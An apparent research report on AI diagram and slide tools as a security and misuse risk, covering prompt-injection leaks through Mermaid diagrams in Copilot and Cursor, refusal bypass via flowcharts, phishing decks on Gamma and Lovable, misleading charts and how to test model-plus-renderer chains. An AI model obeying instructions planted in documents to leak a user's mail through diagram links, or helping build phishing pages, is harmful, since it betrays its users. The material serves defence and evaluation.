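Sites often loosen the settings for harmless reasons. mkdocs-mermaid2's *Tips and Tricks*, the manual for a plugin that adds diagrams to documentation sites, explains that bold text and other HTML formatting in labels require Mermaid's "loose" level. It warns that whoever chooses this level is responsible for the security of the diagram source. That is reasonable while staff write every diagram. If the company later connects an assistant to the site, the loose setting remains, but staff no longer control the source.

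### How to repair a renderer

Makers can combine several repairs, each of which closes some exits and leaves others open.

| Repair | Links | Automatic image requests | Styles that affect the page | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static image, drawn without network access | Removes them | Blocks them | Blocks them | Blocks them |
| Mermaid's "strict" level | Disables clicks | Blocks only those written as HTML tags | Did not stop the 2026 flaws | Blocks those written as HTML tags |
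| Sandboxed frame | May disable them | Does not block them by itself | Keeps them inside the frame | Blocks them |
| Block on outside requests | No effect on clicks | Blocks all but approved addresses | Stops requests, not defacement | Depends on the rules |
| Link allowlist | Permits only approved addresses | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The safest design converts the diagram to a static pixel image on a server and sends only that image to the user. This removes any links and scripts, which SVG, Mermaid's usual output, can contain. The server must also draw the diagram without network access. If it fetches outside images, the data leaks from the server instead of the user's computer. Kashyap and colleagues' benchmark, which blocked network access for model-written drawing code, is a good example to follow.

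When the diagram is delivered as a picture, users can't click a box to open the relevant document, select the text of a label or enlarge the chart without blurring it, and a screen reader needs a separate description. The maker can partly make up for this by offering the diagram code as plain text beside the picture.

**Security levels.** Mermaid's default "strict" level would have disabled the kind of click that the Copilot leak required, but "antiscript", which blocks only scripts, would not. Neither the Copilot leak nor the Cursor leaks needed a script, so blocking only scripts leaves open the routes that researchers used to extract data.

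OSV lists the "sandbox" level as a temporary fix for the 2026 styling flaw because styles inside its isolated frame can't reach the rest of the page. Mermaid warns that this level may break pop-ups and links to other tabs. Isolation protects the surrounding page but not data the model has already written into the diagram. A browser can still load an outside picture from within the frame unless the product blocks such requests separately.

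For the flaw involving fonts and themes, OSV mentions a narrower setting called "secure", which lists the options that a diagram may not change. A site can use it to keep its clickable charts until it upgrades, but the setting does not restrict links or images.

**Blocks on outside requests.** A web page can give the browser a list of approved addresses, known as a content security policy, and the browser then refuses to load pictures or other files from anywhere else. This deals directly with leaks like Cursor's, but it would not have prevented the Copilot diagram leak because it doesn't stop a user from clicking a link to another site. The list must also be short, because any approved site that fetches outside addresses on request creates a way around the policy. SearchLeak got past such a policy through a trusted service that did this.

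**Link allowlists.** If users need clickable diagrams, the maker can permit links only to approved sites, such as the company's own document store. Approving a whole site is risky if outsiders can read its access records or if it forwards visitors elsewhere. The maker can be stricter and permit only complete addresses that existed before the model wrote the diagram. A link to a stored file would then work, but an address the model had assembled from the text of an email would be blocked. Showing users a link's full address before they open it helps a little, though few people can recognise encoded private data in a long address.

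Most assistants should show diagrams as static images by default and offer interactive ones only where a team needs them. A maker that keeps interactive diagrams should apply strict settings, block outside requests and check links, because no single one of these measures stops every leak. Cursor's first fix was incomplete, which is a reason to retest the finished product after each fix, with the model and renderer connected.

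Operators can also remove one of the other two parts of the trifecta. After an assistant reads a stranger's document, they could block its access to the mailbox until the user starts a new conversation, or they could let it draw diagrams only from text that the user typed. Both measures work even if the renderer has an undiscovered flaw. But they also take away much of what people want from an office assistant, which is to combine outside documents with their own files, so companies will probably continue to rely mainly on blocking the routes by which data can leave.

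### Whether this counts as bypassing a safeguard

These leaks defeat data protection even when refusal training works. In the Copilot case, the model searched for emails and drew a diagram, both of which users legitimately ask for every day. The harm came from who gave the instruction and where the data went.

A diagram leak doesn't count toward the bypass rate, because the user made no harmful request. The word "bypass" can also reasonably be used for any defeated protection. Developers also train models to resist instructions hidden in documents, and ReLeak got past a sandbox block meant to keep data in.

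A model could refuse every harmful flowchart in every benchmark and still leak its user's mail through a diagram. Stronger refusal training wouldn't reliably prevent such a leak, and removing links from diagrams wouldn't improve the model's refusals. The developers who train the model have to fix its refusals, but without changing the model, the company that chooses the renderer's settings can block most of the routes through which data could leak.

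A hand-drawn flowchart can get past a model's refusals, but it can't send anything to an outside server. The renderer itself can create the risk of a data leak, so a poorly configured one adds more risk here than it does when a diagram is used to get past refusals.

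## Diagrams and slide decks used to deceive people

People can use a slide deck or chart to deceive others without exploiting any flaw in the software. The best-documented example is phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Misleading charts are harder to count, because people fooled by them often never find out.

### Phishing through hosted slides

Gamma is a slide service that builds presentations with generative AI and hosts them on its website. Abnormal AI's *Multi-Stage Phishing Attack Exploits Gamma, an AI-Powered Presentation Tool* (2025) described a campaign that used Gamma to steal Microsoft passwords. In one example, the attackers took over the email account of the founder of a special education school and sent the phishing email from it. The email appeared to have a PDF attached, but the attachment was a link to a Gamma presentation.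 The presentation showed the logo of an organisation the attackers were impersonating and a button with words such as "View PDF".

The button led to a page that screened out automated visitors, then to a fake Microsoft SharePoint login page. The attackers apparently passed each password to Microsoft as the victim entered it, so the fake page could reject a wrong one. This method can also capture the session cookie that keeps a browser signed in, which lets an attacker into the account even if the owner uses a second login code.

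Email filters traditionally examine the sender's domain, scan attachments for malware and look for links to known malicious sites (Wojtyla, 2025, *Inside the New Wave of Phishing Attacks*). None of these checks would have caught the school founder's email. It came from the domain it named, so it passed the standard sender checks. It had no attachment to scan, and its link led to Gamma, a domain with no history of malicious activity. A scanner that followed the link would have found a logo and a button, and the screening page would have stopped most scanners from going further.

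A company could block Gamma altogether, but its employees would then lose access to every honest presentation on the site. According to *Gamma*, Slack's listing for its connection to the service, people use Gamma to create more than a million decks, documents and websites a day.

### What the AI contributed

Generative AI seems to have mattered little in the Gamma campaign. Wojtyla had described the same scheme a month earlier on Canva, Figma and Lucidchart, without mentioning AI-generated content. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse Evernote, Other Shared Platforms for Credential Phishing* reported phishing through Canva and the chart maker Infogram in about 2020, before today's generative tools. *Google Presentations Abused for Phishing* (Ullrich, January 2026) described a similar attack that used ordinary Google slides.

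The deception also didn't depend on polished writing. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered Presentation Tool Leveraged in Phishing Attacks* (2025) noted that Abnormal AI's example contained grammatical errors and an inappropriate web address for a SharePoint login. A person can put a logo, a sentence and a button on a slide in a few minutes with any office software, so generating that slide with an AI tool adds little risk.

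New AI services give attackers more domains with clean reputations. Abnormal AI points out that few companies' security training covers Gamma, so employees may be less suspicious of it than of services they have been warned about. In April 2026, Trend Micro found attackers using the share links of Kuse, an AI workspace, to host a blurred document that led to a fake login page. But attackers also succeed with well-known services. In *Bypassing the Gatekeepers*, Ravichandhiran, Jalal and colleagues (2026) traced a campaign through six Google services, and Microsoft says that phishing links evade detection more easily when they use SharePoint because it is familiar.

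Hosted documents account for a minority of phishing. Carr (2025), in *Threat Actors Abuse Trust in Cloud Collaboration Platforms*, found that document-hosting sites featured in 8.8% of campaigns to steal login details in 2024. Canva accounted for just under 9% of the abuse of these sites, or about 0.8% of all campaigns to steal login details. Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) covers nearly 800,000 email attacks from the second half of 2025 and puts file-sharing lures at 12.4% of phishing. That figure includes emails that only imitate a file-sharing service. Both sets of figures come from email security companies and depend on which customers those companies protect.

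The case for increased risk is stronger with AI website builders. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reported that its researchers could use one or two prompts to make working phishing sites on a service called Lovable, including the software that collects victims' details. People could always copy an existing website's appearance, but building something new used to take time and some knowledge of web development. Since February 2025, Proofpoint has detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable URLs in emails each month.

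Phishing becomes even cheaper when the tool that builds a page also hosts it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Spot Uptick in Use of Vercel for Phishing Campaigns* reported a warning from the security company Cofense about v0, another AI website builder. Most of v0's features are available for $20 a month, and it both builds and hosts the pages. A slide service that also publishes websites, as Gamma does, could offer some of the same advantages. However, if a slide only links to a fake login page, the attacker must still build that page.

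### What Gamma did, and what hosts can do

Gamma's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) had banned phishing and impersonation since July 2024, months before the campaign. It makes users solely responsible for what they publish, including anything Gamma's AI generates, and allows the company to suspend accounts without notice. Dark Reading asked Gamma to comment on the campaign but had not received a reply by the time it published.

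Gamma now has a "Report this page" button, and its staff review the reports. It also warns users about some links to outside sites. It isn't clear whether Gamma introduced either measure because of the campaign. Lovable's response is better documented. According to Proofpoint, the company took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. In July 2025, Lovable introduced checks on users' prompts and daily scans of published sites.

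**Abuse reports.** A report can only help after somebody has seen the page, so its value depends on how quickly the host acts. If clicks on a phishing link halve every six hours, removing the page after six hours prevents half of them, but removing it after two days prevents fewer than one in 200. Carr found that Canva acted quickly on reports, while Adobe and Dropbox could take days. The fake login site had often gone offline before Adobe removed the document that linked to it.

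Viewers also need to see how to report a deceptive deck. Google normally shows a footer with a phishing warning and a report link beneath shared slides, but Ullrich found that the footer disappears when the owner publishes the deck as a web page. A host could keep the report link on every public page, however the owner shares the deck.

Hosts can scan slide decks for malicious links and suspicious patterns, such as many new accounts linking to the same outside page. They can detect these patterns because they have data from many accounts, while an email filter may have only one message to check. As with filters on uploaded diagrams, most of the pages flagged by even an accurate scanner may be legitimate, so hosts need people to review them or a milder response than immediate removal.

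Attackers can also hide the destination from scanners. Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*, reported on Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service that shows scanners harmless decoy pages. Trend Micro recommends checking links when the email arrives and again when the user clicks them. The second check catches pages that turn malicious after delivery, but it can still fail if the scanner and the user receive different pages.

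Wojtyla told Dark Reading that hosts could warn people when a link takes them to another site. This works even if a scanner can't see the final page, but it makes legitimate links look dangerous. In *Please to not display an external link warning, unknown link*, 김 complained that Gamma's warning would stop customers from filling in a form that collects sales enquiries with their consent. Gamma could show its strongest warning only for new accounts or unfamiliar destinations, but this would miss attackers who take over established accounts.

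The most reliable protection is at login. Trend Micro recommends hardware security keys, which work only on the website where the user registered them. Even if a fake Microsoft page fools an employee, the key won't sign in to it. The protection is the same whether a person or a model made the slides.

### How charts mislead

A false statement can seem better supported when it appears as a chart. "Crime has soared" is vague, but a line rising from 41.2 to 63.8 looks like the result of careful measurement. A logo and a source note can make the chart look like the work of a statistics office. In a flowchart, an arrow between two boxes can suggest that one thing causes another without any argument for it.

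The underlying numbers don't have to be false. *How to Lie with Statistics* described such tricks in the 1950s, as *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) recounts. A common one is to start the vertical axis above zero, which makes small differences look large. *Why Change My Design* (2023) describes a measure of this kind of distortion, Edward Tufte's Lie Factor, which can be written as:

Lie Factor = size of the effect shown in the graphic / size of the effect in the data

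Suppose a company's sales rise from 50 to 55, an increase of 10%. If the axis of a bar chart starts at 45, the bars are 5 and 10 units tall, so the second looks 100% larger. The Lie Factor is 100 / 10, or 10. If the axis started at zero, it would be 1.

Experiments have repeatedly found that these distortions mislead readers. *Why Change My Design* describes a crowdsourced experiment by Pandey and colleagues on designs that exaggerated or understated a difference and designs that could leave a reader believing the opposite of what the data showed. Correll and colleagues tested whether different ways of drawing a shortened axis reduced the misleading effect.

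People can misread a chart without changing their minds because of it. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023) examined people's attitudes to a topic separately from their beliefs about the relationship in the data, before and after they saw a series of scatterplots. It also describes two earlier crowdsourced experiments in which people's existing beliefs biased the statistical values they read from charts. People may therefore exaggerate a false chart's claim further if they already agree with it, or resist the claim if they don't.

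If 60% of readers misread a chart and 20% of those change their opinion as a result, the chart persuades 12% of its readers. But if the same false claim would persuade 9% as a plain sentence, the chart adds only 3 percentage points. To measure this effect, researchers need to give comparable groups the same claim as a sentence, a table and a chart, then ask them some time later what they believe.

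Showing uncertainty might reduce a chart's false precision. *When do data visualizations persuade?* cites research in which stating uncertainty in numbers reduced trust only slightly, although chart makers worry that it obscures their message. A chart tool could ask for a margin of error whenever a user presents a survey result. This would help careless users, but dishonest users could invent the margin too.

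### False infographics and scientific figures

People can make most misleading charts with ordinary office software and no language model. Shortening an axis, for example, takes seconds. Jones's book *How to Lie with Charts* covers spreadsheets and slideshow programs, and *Why Change My Design* mentions a class exercise in which students changed visualisation settings to deceive one another.

Generative tools are more useful when the deception needs many versions or believable detail. A model could translate a false health infographic into ten languages, adapt its examples to each country and invent consistent figures. An image model can also draw illustrations a person would otherwise have to find or commission. Misspelt labels are not a reliable sign of such images, because image models can improve at lettering without becoming more accurate.

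A test of how easily image models make false infographics should measure the share of requests that produce a legible infographic with the false claim intact. Counting only refusals would miss cases where a model agrees to draw a chart but corrects the false number, adds a notice that the data is fictional, or garbles the central claim. The test also needs harmless requests, such as a teacher's clearly marked example of a misleading chart, to measure over-refusal.

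The risk from a scientific figure depends on whether it explains an idea or presents evidence. A mistake in a drawing of how a cell divides may confuse students, but it won't make an experiment look successful. A graph of measurements is evidence, but anyone willing to invent the numbers could already draw one in a spreadsheet. A language model might help them by generating data with realistic variation, which would otherwise take some statistical skill.

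Image models probably add the most risk when they generate pictures that are supposed to record something real, such as microscope images. A person who fakes one in an image editor often starts from a real photograph, and investigators may recognise copied or altered areas, but a newly generated picture has no original to find. Journals can ask for the instrument's raw files and the data behind each graph, though a determined fraudster may fake these too. Independent replication is slower and costs more, but it doesn't depend on how convincing the picture looks.

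Software can help check charts made from code or data, because the axis range and values exist as text. A chart tool could flag a bar chart whose axis starts above zero, or calculate the chart's Lie Factor, before the user exports it. It couldn't detect invented sales figures unless it had the company's accounts.

Such checks also matter for software that reads charts. An agent that misreads a chart of prices could place a bad order. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests agents on tasks that depend on misleading charts, while earlier studies mostly tested whether a model could interpret or correct such a chart in isolation.

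### Whether a slide tool refuses less than a chat assistant

A slide tool might well accept requests that the same model would refuse in chat. The tool's standing instructions may tell the model to complete a deck whatever the topic, and splitting the work into separate slides can hide its purpose. The company behind the chat assistant may also run filters that the slide company doesn't use, but the slide company may add checks of its own.

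Proofpoint's account offers some support for this suspicion. Its researchers built fake phishing sites on Lovable without resistance, and the tool added deceptive wording of its own. When they asked ChatGPT about a similar project, it replied that creating and deploying such a site would violate OpenAI's policies. But Lovable is a website builder, and the two services may have used different models. Lovable has since added checks. The episode shows that one product had weak safeguards, but not whether putting a model inside a slide tool makes it refuse less.

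Gamma's policy bans "false, deceptive or misleading information", but that doesn't establish what the model will refuse to write either.

A controlled test would use the same version of one model and the same requests throughout, such as fake investment decks and false health infographics, together with similar harmless requests. It would compare four set-ups:

| Set-up | What changes from the row above |
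|---|---|
| Chat assistant, asked for ordinary text | Starting point |
| Chat assistant, asked for slides | The form of the answer |
| Model with the slide tool's instructions, without filters | The instructions, and the loss of the chat assistant's filters |
| Complete slide product | The slide company's filters and other checks |

To separate the two changes in the third row, the testers would also need to run the chat assistant without its filters. Outsiders can usually test only the two chat set-ups and the complete product, and they may not know which model the product uses, so the slide company would have to cooperate.

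People should judge the finished decks without knowing which set-up produced each one. A refusal count would miss a tool that accepts the request but leaves out the false claim. If the chat assistant refused 80% of 400 harmful requests and the slide product refused 70%, the 10-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, assuming the two sets of results were independent. A few striking examples would be far too little evidence of such a difference.

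Even strong refusal training would have limited value against phishing decks. A request for a slide with a company's logo and a "View PDF" button is normal when it comes from that company, and an ordinary chat assistant would probably help with it too. Whether the slide is fraudulent depends on who sends it and where the link leads, and the host can investigate both better than the model can.

### Provenance marks and screenshots

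A provenance mark records where a file came from or how it was made. It can be a visible label, signed data stored with the file, or a watermark, which is a faint pattern in an image's pixels. Gamma's policy requires users to disclose the role of AI "in a manner that no reader could miss or not understand", but criminals have no reason to comply.

| Mark | After a screenshot | After someone redraws the chart |
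|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Remains unless the person crops it out | Disappears unless copied |
| Signed data in the file | Disappears | Disappears |
| Watermark in the pixels | May survive, but cropping or compression can weaken it | Disappears |

Screenshots are a serious limit because people often share charts that way on social media and in messages. Diagrams are also easy to redraw. A person can copy a simple bar chart into a spreadsheet in minutes, whereas recreating a realistic photograph would be much harder. A diagram drawn from code may never have had a watermark, because the renderer produces the picture without using the image model's marking system.

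A mark that identifies AI-generated content also doesn't show whether the content is accurate, which is what most readers care about. A dishonest chart made in a spreadsheet would have no mark, even though an accurate chart made with AI would have one. If readers learned to trust unmarked charts, the marks could even help people who make false charts by hand. That problem would remain even if the law required every honest provider to mark its output.

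Marks are more useful for confirming who published something. A health agency could sign its own charts, and a newsroom could check the signature on a file before using it. A screenshot would lose the signature, so the agency should also print a short address on each chart where readers can find the original and its data. A forger can copy the address, but the false numbers won't match the data on the agency's website.

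## How to test a model and its diagram tool together

A language model and a diagram tool can each pass their own safety tests and still cause harm once a company connects them. One reason is that each part receives only some of the information. The model may never receive the finished picture, and the renderer normally receives only diagram code. The people responsible for each part may also assume that someone else is checking for problems. A model's provider may expect the renderer to remove dangerous links, while the renderer's developers may assume that only trustworthy people will write diagrams. In the Copilot case, the mail search and the clickable diagrams both worked as designed, but combining them caused the leak.

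Separate tests can also miss harm that depends on several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people could complete some harmful tasks far more often with a combination of models than with any one of them. Each model was safe by itself, and nobody had to get past its safeguards. A slide service that uses one company's model for text and another's for pictures also combines models, so its maker needs more than a separate safety report on each.

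To assess the whole chain, a tester can map the data flows, state the harm and the attacker, run requests end to end, compare the results with a baseline, check harmless use, and repeat the work after changes.

### Mapping the data flows

A data-flow map lists every point where data passes from one part to another, what passes, and who controls the part that receives it. Suppose a company rents a language model, connects it to another firm's diagram tool, and displays the result in its own office software. Its map might begin like this:

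| Data | Goes to | Who runs that part | What that part doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request and uploaded files | Language model | The model's provider | The finished diagram |
| Diagram code | Renderer | The diagram firm | The request and the files |
| Finished picture or page | Office software | The company itself | The files, if only the model's provider logs them |
| The same picture, in a later task | A second model | Possibly another provider | Who made the diagram and why |

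The map shows which checks are possible. Only the company that runs the office software can compare the user's request with the finished page, because neither of the other firms receives both. A stranger without an account can control part of the first row by writing a document that the model reads. The map should also include data that leaves the chain, such as a browser's requests for outside images, and state how long each firm keeps its logs.

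A map based on documentation may be out of date. The tester can check it by putting a harmless, unusual phrase into a document and searching for that phrase in each part's logs and in the network traffic. If the phrase turns up somewhere the map doesn't show, the map is incomplete.

### Stating the harm and the attacker

Nobody can test whether a chain is "safe" in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process that starts with a definite requirement. If a usage policy forbids users to do something with the model, the developer turns this into a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing it, and names the attackers and assumptions it has in mind. For a diagram chain, the requirements might be:

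- A novice with an ordinary account can't get help by uploading a diagram that the assistant would refuse in text. The measure is a bypass rate.
- An outsider who can only send the user a document can't make a diagram transmit the user's data. The measure is a record of network traffic.
- A person with a new account can't keep phishing decks online for long. The measure is the time from publication to removal.

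The developer should set the pass mark for each before running any tests, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. In a diagram chain, removing links is a system safeguard, banning an account is an access safeguard, and rewarding people who report flaws is a maintenance safeguard.

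The remaining steps are to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. The Institute recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

The Institute wrote these principles for developers of frontier models. A diagram firm that rents a model won't know everything the plan calls for, but it can describe the parts it controls and list what it doesn't know. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, recommends assessing safeguards for each major deployment configuration, because different platforms may offer the same model with different safeguards. By the same reasoning, testers should report separate results for an assistant with its diagram tool on and off.

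### Running requests from end to end

In an end-to-end test, the tester submits each request where a customer would and records all the resulting text, diagram code, pictures, network requests and any agent actions. The settings should match those of the live product.

Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests is a poor substitute for testing the model and filter together. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of harmful answers, together they let through 1% of harmful requests only if they fail independently. But both might well fail on the same unusual diagram, and if the filter misses every harmful answer the model gives, 10% get through.

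Testers also need a rule for requests that never reach the model. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated five models' answers to harmful prompts with pictures. For some prompts there was no GPT-5 answer to rate, because the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform had rejected them. These cases are missing data in an evaluation of the model alone, but an evaluation of a product should include them in the total as requests that the safeguards stopped.

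Suppose a filter blocks 30 of 100 harmful requests and the model gives harmful answers to 35 of the other 70. The product's bypass rate is 35%, but the rate for requests that reach the model is 50%. The tester should report both, because the company may later move the model to a platform with a weaker filter.

### Four versions of each request

A high bypass rate for generated diagrams doesn't show that the generator caused it. To isolate the tool's contribution, the tester can give the same model the same content in four versions, which researchers call arms:

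| Arm | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| T | The text, typed |
| P | The same text as a plain image |
| D | The same text in a diagram from ordinary software |
| G | The same text in a diagram from the generator |

If each letter also stands for that arm's bypass rate, then:

G − T = (P − T) + (D − P) + (G − D)

The first two differences separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the boxes and arrows, as in the breakdown of the modality gap. G − D measures the generator's marginal risk over software that people already had, expressed as a bypass rate.

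For example, suppose the rates are 10% for typed text, 14% for the plain image, 30% for the ordinary diagram and 32% for the generated one. A tester who compared only typed text with the generated diagram would attribute the whole 22-point rise to the generator. With all four conditions, the tester can attribute 4 points to the use of an image, 16 to the diagram form and 2 to the generator. In this case, better refusal training on diagrams would help far more than changing the generator.

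The typed version has to include every step in the diagram. All four arms should use the same model version, accompanying message, filters and number of attempts, and the lettering should be equally legible in the three arms with images. The tester should run the arms in random order, in case the provider changes something during the test.

Generators complicate the last arm because they tend to rewrite their input. If the tool adds a step or makes a label more precise, G − D combines the effect of the new wording with the effect of the new layout. The tester can separate the two effects by running the generator once with fixed labels and once with rewriting allowed. A request that the generator refuses to draw counts as stopped and stays in the total.

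It also matters whether the model understood each image. Noe and colleagues graded this separately from safety and found 38 answers in which the model had plainly misread the picture. Of these, 25 were harmless but useless, 4 were both safe and useful, and 9 were unsafe, for instance because the model recommended a dangerous action different from the one the user had asked about. So a tester shouldn't discard answers based on misread images or assume they are safe.

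The four test arms suit diagrams that a user uploads. For data leaks, it is useful to compare the product with its renderer on and off, using a document that contains only a harmless marker phrase.

### How much 50 requests can show

Many published rates come from small samples. In the flowchart tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o's bypass rate of 30% represents 15 of 50 requests. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a rate p from n requests, the Wilson interval, is:

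(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 15 of 50, this gives a range of about 19% to 44%. The range is valid only if the 50 requests are a random sample of the ones that matter, but researchers usually choose them by hand. Narrowing the range to about 5 percentage points either side of 30% would take roughly 320 requests.

A result of zero needs the same caution. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bypass rate on those 50 requests to 0%, but a model with a true rate of 6% would also produce no bypasses in 50 requests about one time in 20.

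The four-arm design makes better use of a small sample because every request appears in every arm. Suppose 20 of 100 requests get through as text and 30 as diagrams. If the two arms used different requests, the confidence interval for the 10-point difference would run from about −2 to 22 points, so there might be no difference. If they used the same requests, and 15 got through in both forms, 5 only as text and 15 only as diagrams, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

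Noe and colleagues used McNemar's test for this kind of comparison. The test uses only the requests whose outcome changed, here 15 in one direction and 5 in the other. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Noe and colleagues had at most 80 cases per model and caution that some of their non-significant results may reflect the small sample and the models' inconsistency.

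Testing three differences is more likely to produce at least one false alarm than testing one. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. If the question is about the tool, that comparison should be G − D.

### Counting any of several tries

The 30% figure for GPT-4o also depends on a scoring rule, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues counted a request as a bypass if any of three layouts got through. Suppose the separate layouts succeed 8%, 24% and 14% of the time. If the tries were independent, the chance that at least one works would be:

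1 − (0.92 × 0.76 × 0.86) = 0.40, or 40%

In a set of 50 requests, those rates are 4, 12 and 7 successes. The number of requests that succeeded at least once could be as low as 12, if the same requests kept succeeding, or as high as 23, if none succeeded twice. A total of 15, or 30%, is near the bottom of that range. Most of the successes therefore overlap, and trying another layout helps less than the independent calculation suggests.

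Testers can validly report the success rate for a single try, which describes an ordinary user who uploads one chart, or the rate for any of three tries, which describes an attacker who keeps going. But every arm of a comparison needs the same number of tries. If typed requests succeed 14% of the time on one try, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 36% of the time, so a rate of 30% for any of three diagrams wouldn't show that diagrams are riskier.

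A study that tests 50 requests in three layouts each has 150 images, but its confidence interval should still be based on 50 requests, because the results for the three layouts of the same request are related.

### Judging the answers

An end-to-end test can produce thousands of answers, and most researchers use a language model to judge them. Noe and colleagues checked two judges, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o, against human ratings of their 400-case set. The useful measures are recall (the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags) and precision (the share of its flags that people agree with). The last column below shows the unsafe rate each judge would report, given its recall and precision, if 10% of the answers were unsafe, which is close to the actual share in the study.

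| Judge | Information supplied | Recall | Precision | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text only | 0.28 | 0.45 | 6.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text and image | 0.32 | 0.58 | 5.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text and reference answer | 0.51 | 0.44 | 11.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text, image and reference answer | 0.48 | 0.56 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 0.24 | 0.37 | 6.5% |
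| GPT-4o | Text and image | 0.34 | 0.45 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text and reference answer | 0.60 | 0.32 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | Text, image and reference answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 23.3% |

Without a reference answer (a good reply written or edited by people), the judges missed at least two thirds of the unsafe answers. With one, they found 48% to 70% of the unsafe answers, but GPT-4o also began to mark down safe answers for being brief, such as a plain "no". The measured bypass rate for the same set of answers could be 5.5% or 23.3%, depending on the judge and its instructions.

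A reported rate near the true one doesn't prove that the judge is good. Gemini-3-Flash with text and a reference answer would report 11.6%, which is close to the true rate only because its false alarms roughly offset the unsafe answers it misses. Noe and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored between 0.45 and 0.55 even with reference answers, while two people agreed with each other at 0.68 on answers about images and 0.81 on answers to text. GPT-4o also rated answers from GPT-5, a model in its own family, 0.85 points higher than people did on a five-point scale.

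The evaluation used Japanese answers and pictures of objects and people, so a judge of English answers about flowcharts might do better or worse. Still, a judge whose error rate differs between arms can report a gap where there is none. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe in both the text arm and the diagram arm, and the judge catches 60% of the unsafe answers in one arm and 40% in the other. Ignoring false alarms, it would report that 12% of answers are unsafe in the first arm and 8% in the second.

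The four-arm design can reduce this problem. Because the content is the same in every arm, the tester can give the judge the same typed transcript and reference answer each time, without revealing which format the model received. People should then check the answers the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. If the judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers and people confirm 50, the rate of unsafe answers seems to be 5%. But if people also find 5 unsafe answers in a sample of 100 from the 900 it passed, about 45 of those 900 are probably unsafe, and the better estimate is 9.5%.

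### Checking that harmless diagrams still work

The tester should also run harmless requests through the same four arms to measure over-refusal. *Towards a Common Standard* recommends publishing false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside measures of safety. The harmless set should include requests for ordinary office flowcharts and for charts that resemble harmful ones, such as laboratory safety procedures.

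A test should measure how informative a model's answers are, as well as count its refusals. Noe and colleagues used a scale on which 1 and 2 are unsafe, 3 is safe but useless, and 4 and 5 are safe and informative. On one set of harmful prompts, the Japanese model LLM-JP-4-VL and the Chinese model Qwen3-VL both gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time. But 54.3% of Qwen3-VL's answers scored 4 or 5, while none of LLM-JP-4-VL's did, and many of LLM-JP-4-VL's were little more than "no".

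The same scale revealed an effect of format that a bypass rate, which counts only unsafe answers, would have missed. When Noe and colleagues replaced a picture with a matching description in words, the open models gave unsafe answers about as often as before, but their safe answers became more useful.

After any repair to the renderer, a tester should also check that each harmless diagram still has the right labels, arrows and links to approved documents, and that people who use screen readers can still follow it.

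### From a bypass to expected harm

A company needs more than a bypass rate to decide whether its product is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much effort a bypass takes and using that to estimate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

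To gather evidence, the developer first pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represents one route to harm. The developer then records how many requests each member gets answered over time, grading each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. These records produce a curve of effort against help received.

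The developer combines these curves with estimates of how people would behave. For any version of the assistant, the expected yearly harm is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards don't change what a person eventually learns in this model, but they delay it. If someone makes Q requests a day and spends an extra E(r) days getting r of them answered, then:

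p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The assistant's contribution to risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

An example with invented numbers shows how a weakness to diagrams would enter the calculation. Suppose 20 people a year attempt something that requires 60 answers at three a day. Each has a 10% chance of success after getting all 60 answers and no chance before then. Without any assistant, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year.

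| Assistant | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards, typed requests only | 60 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Same safeguards, with an easier route through diagrams | 25 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A red team that only typed its requests would report an added risk of 0.1 successes a year, when the real figure is seven times as high. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues claim that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the live product. They also claim that the red team is more capable than the novices it represents and has comparable resources. If the product accepts diagrams, both claims fail unless the red team can use diagrams too.

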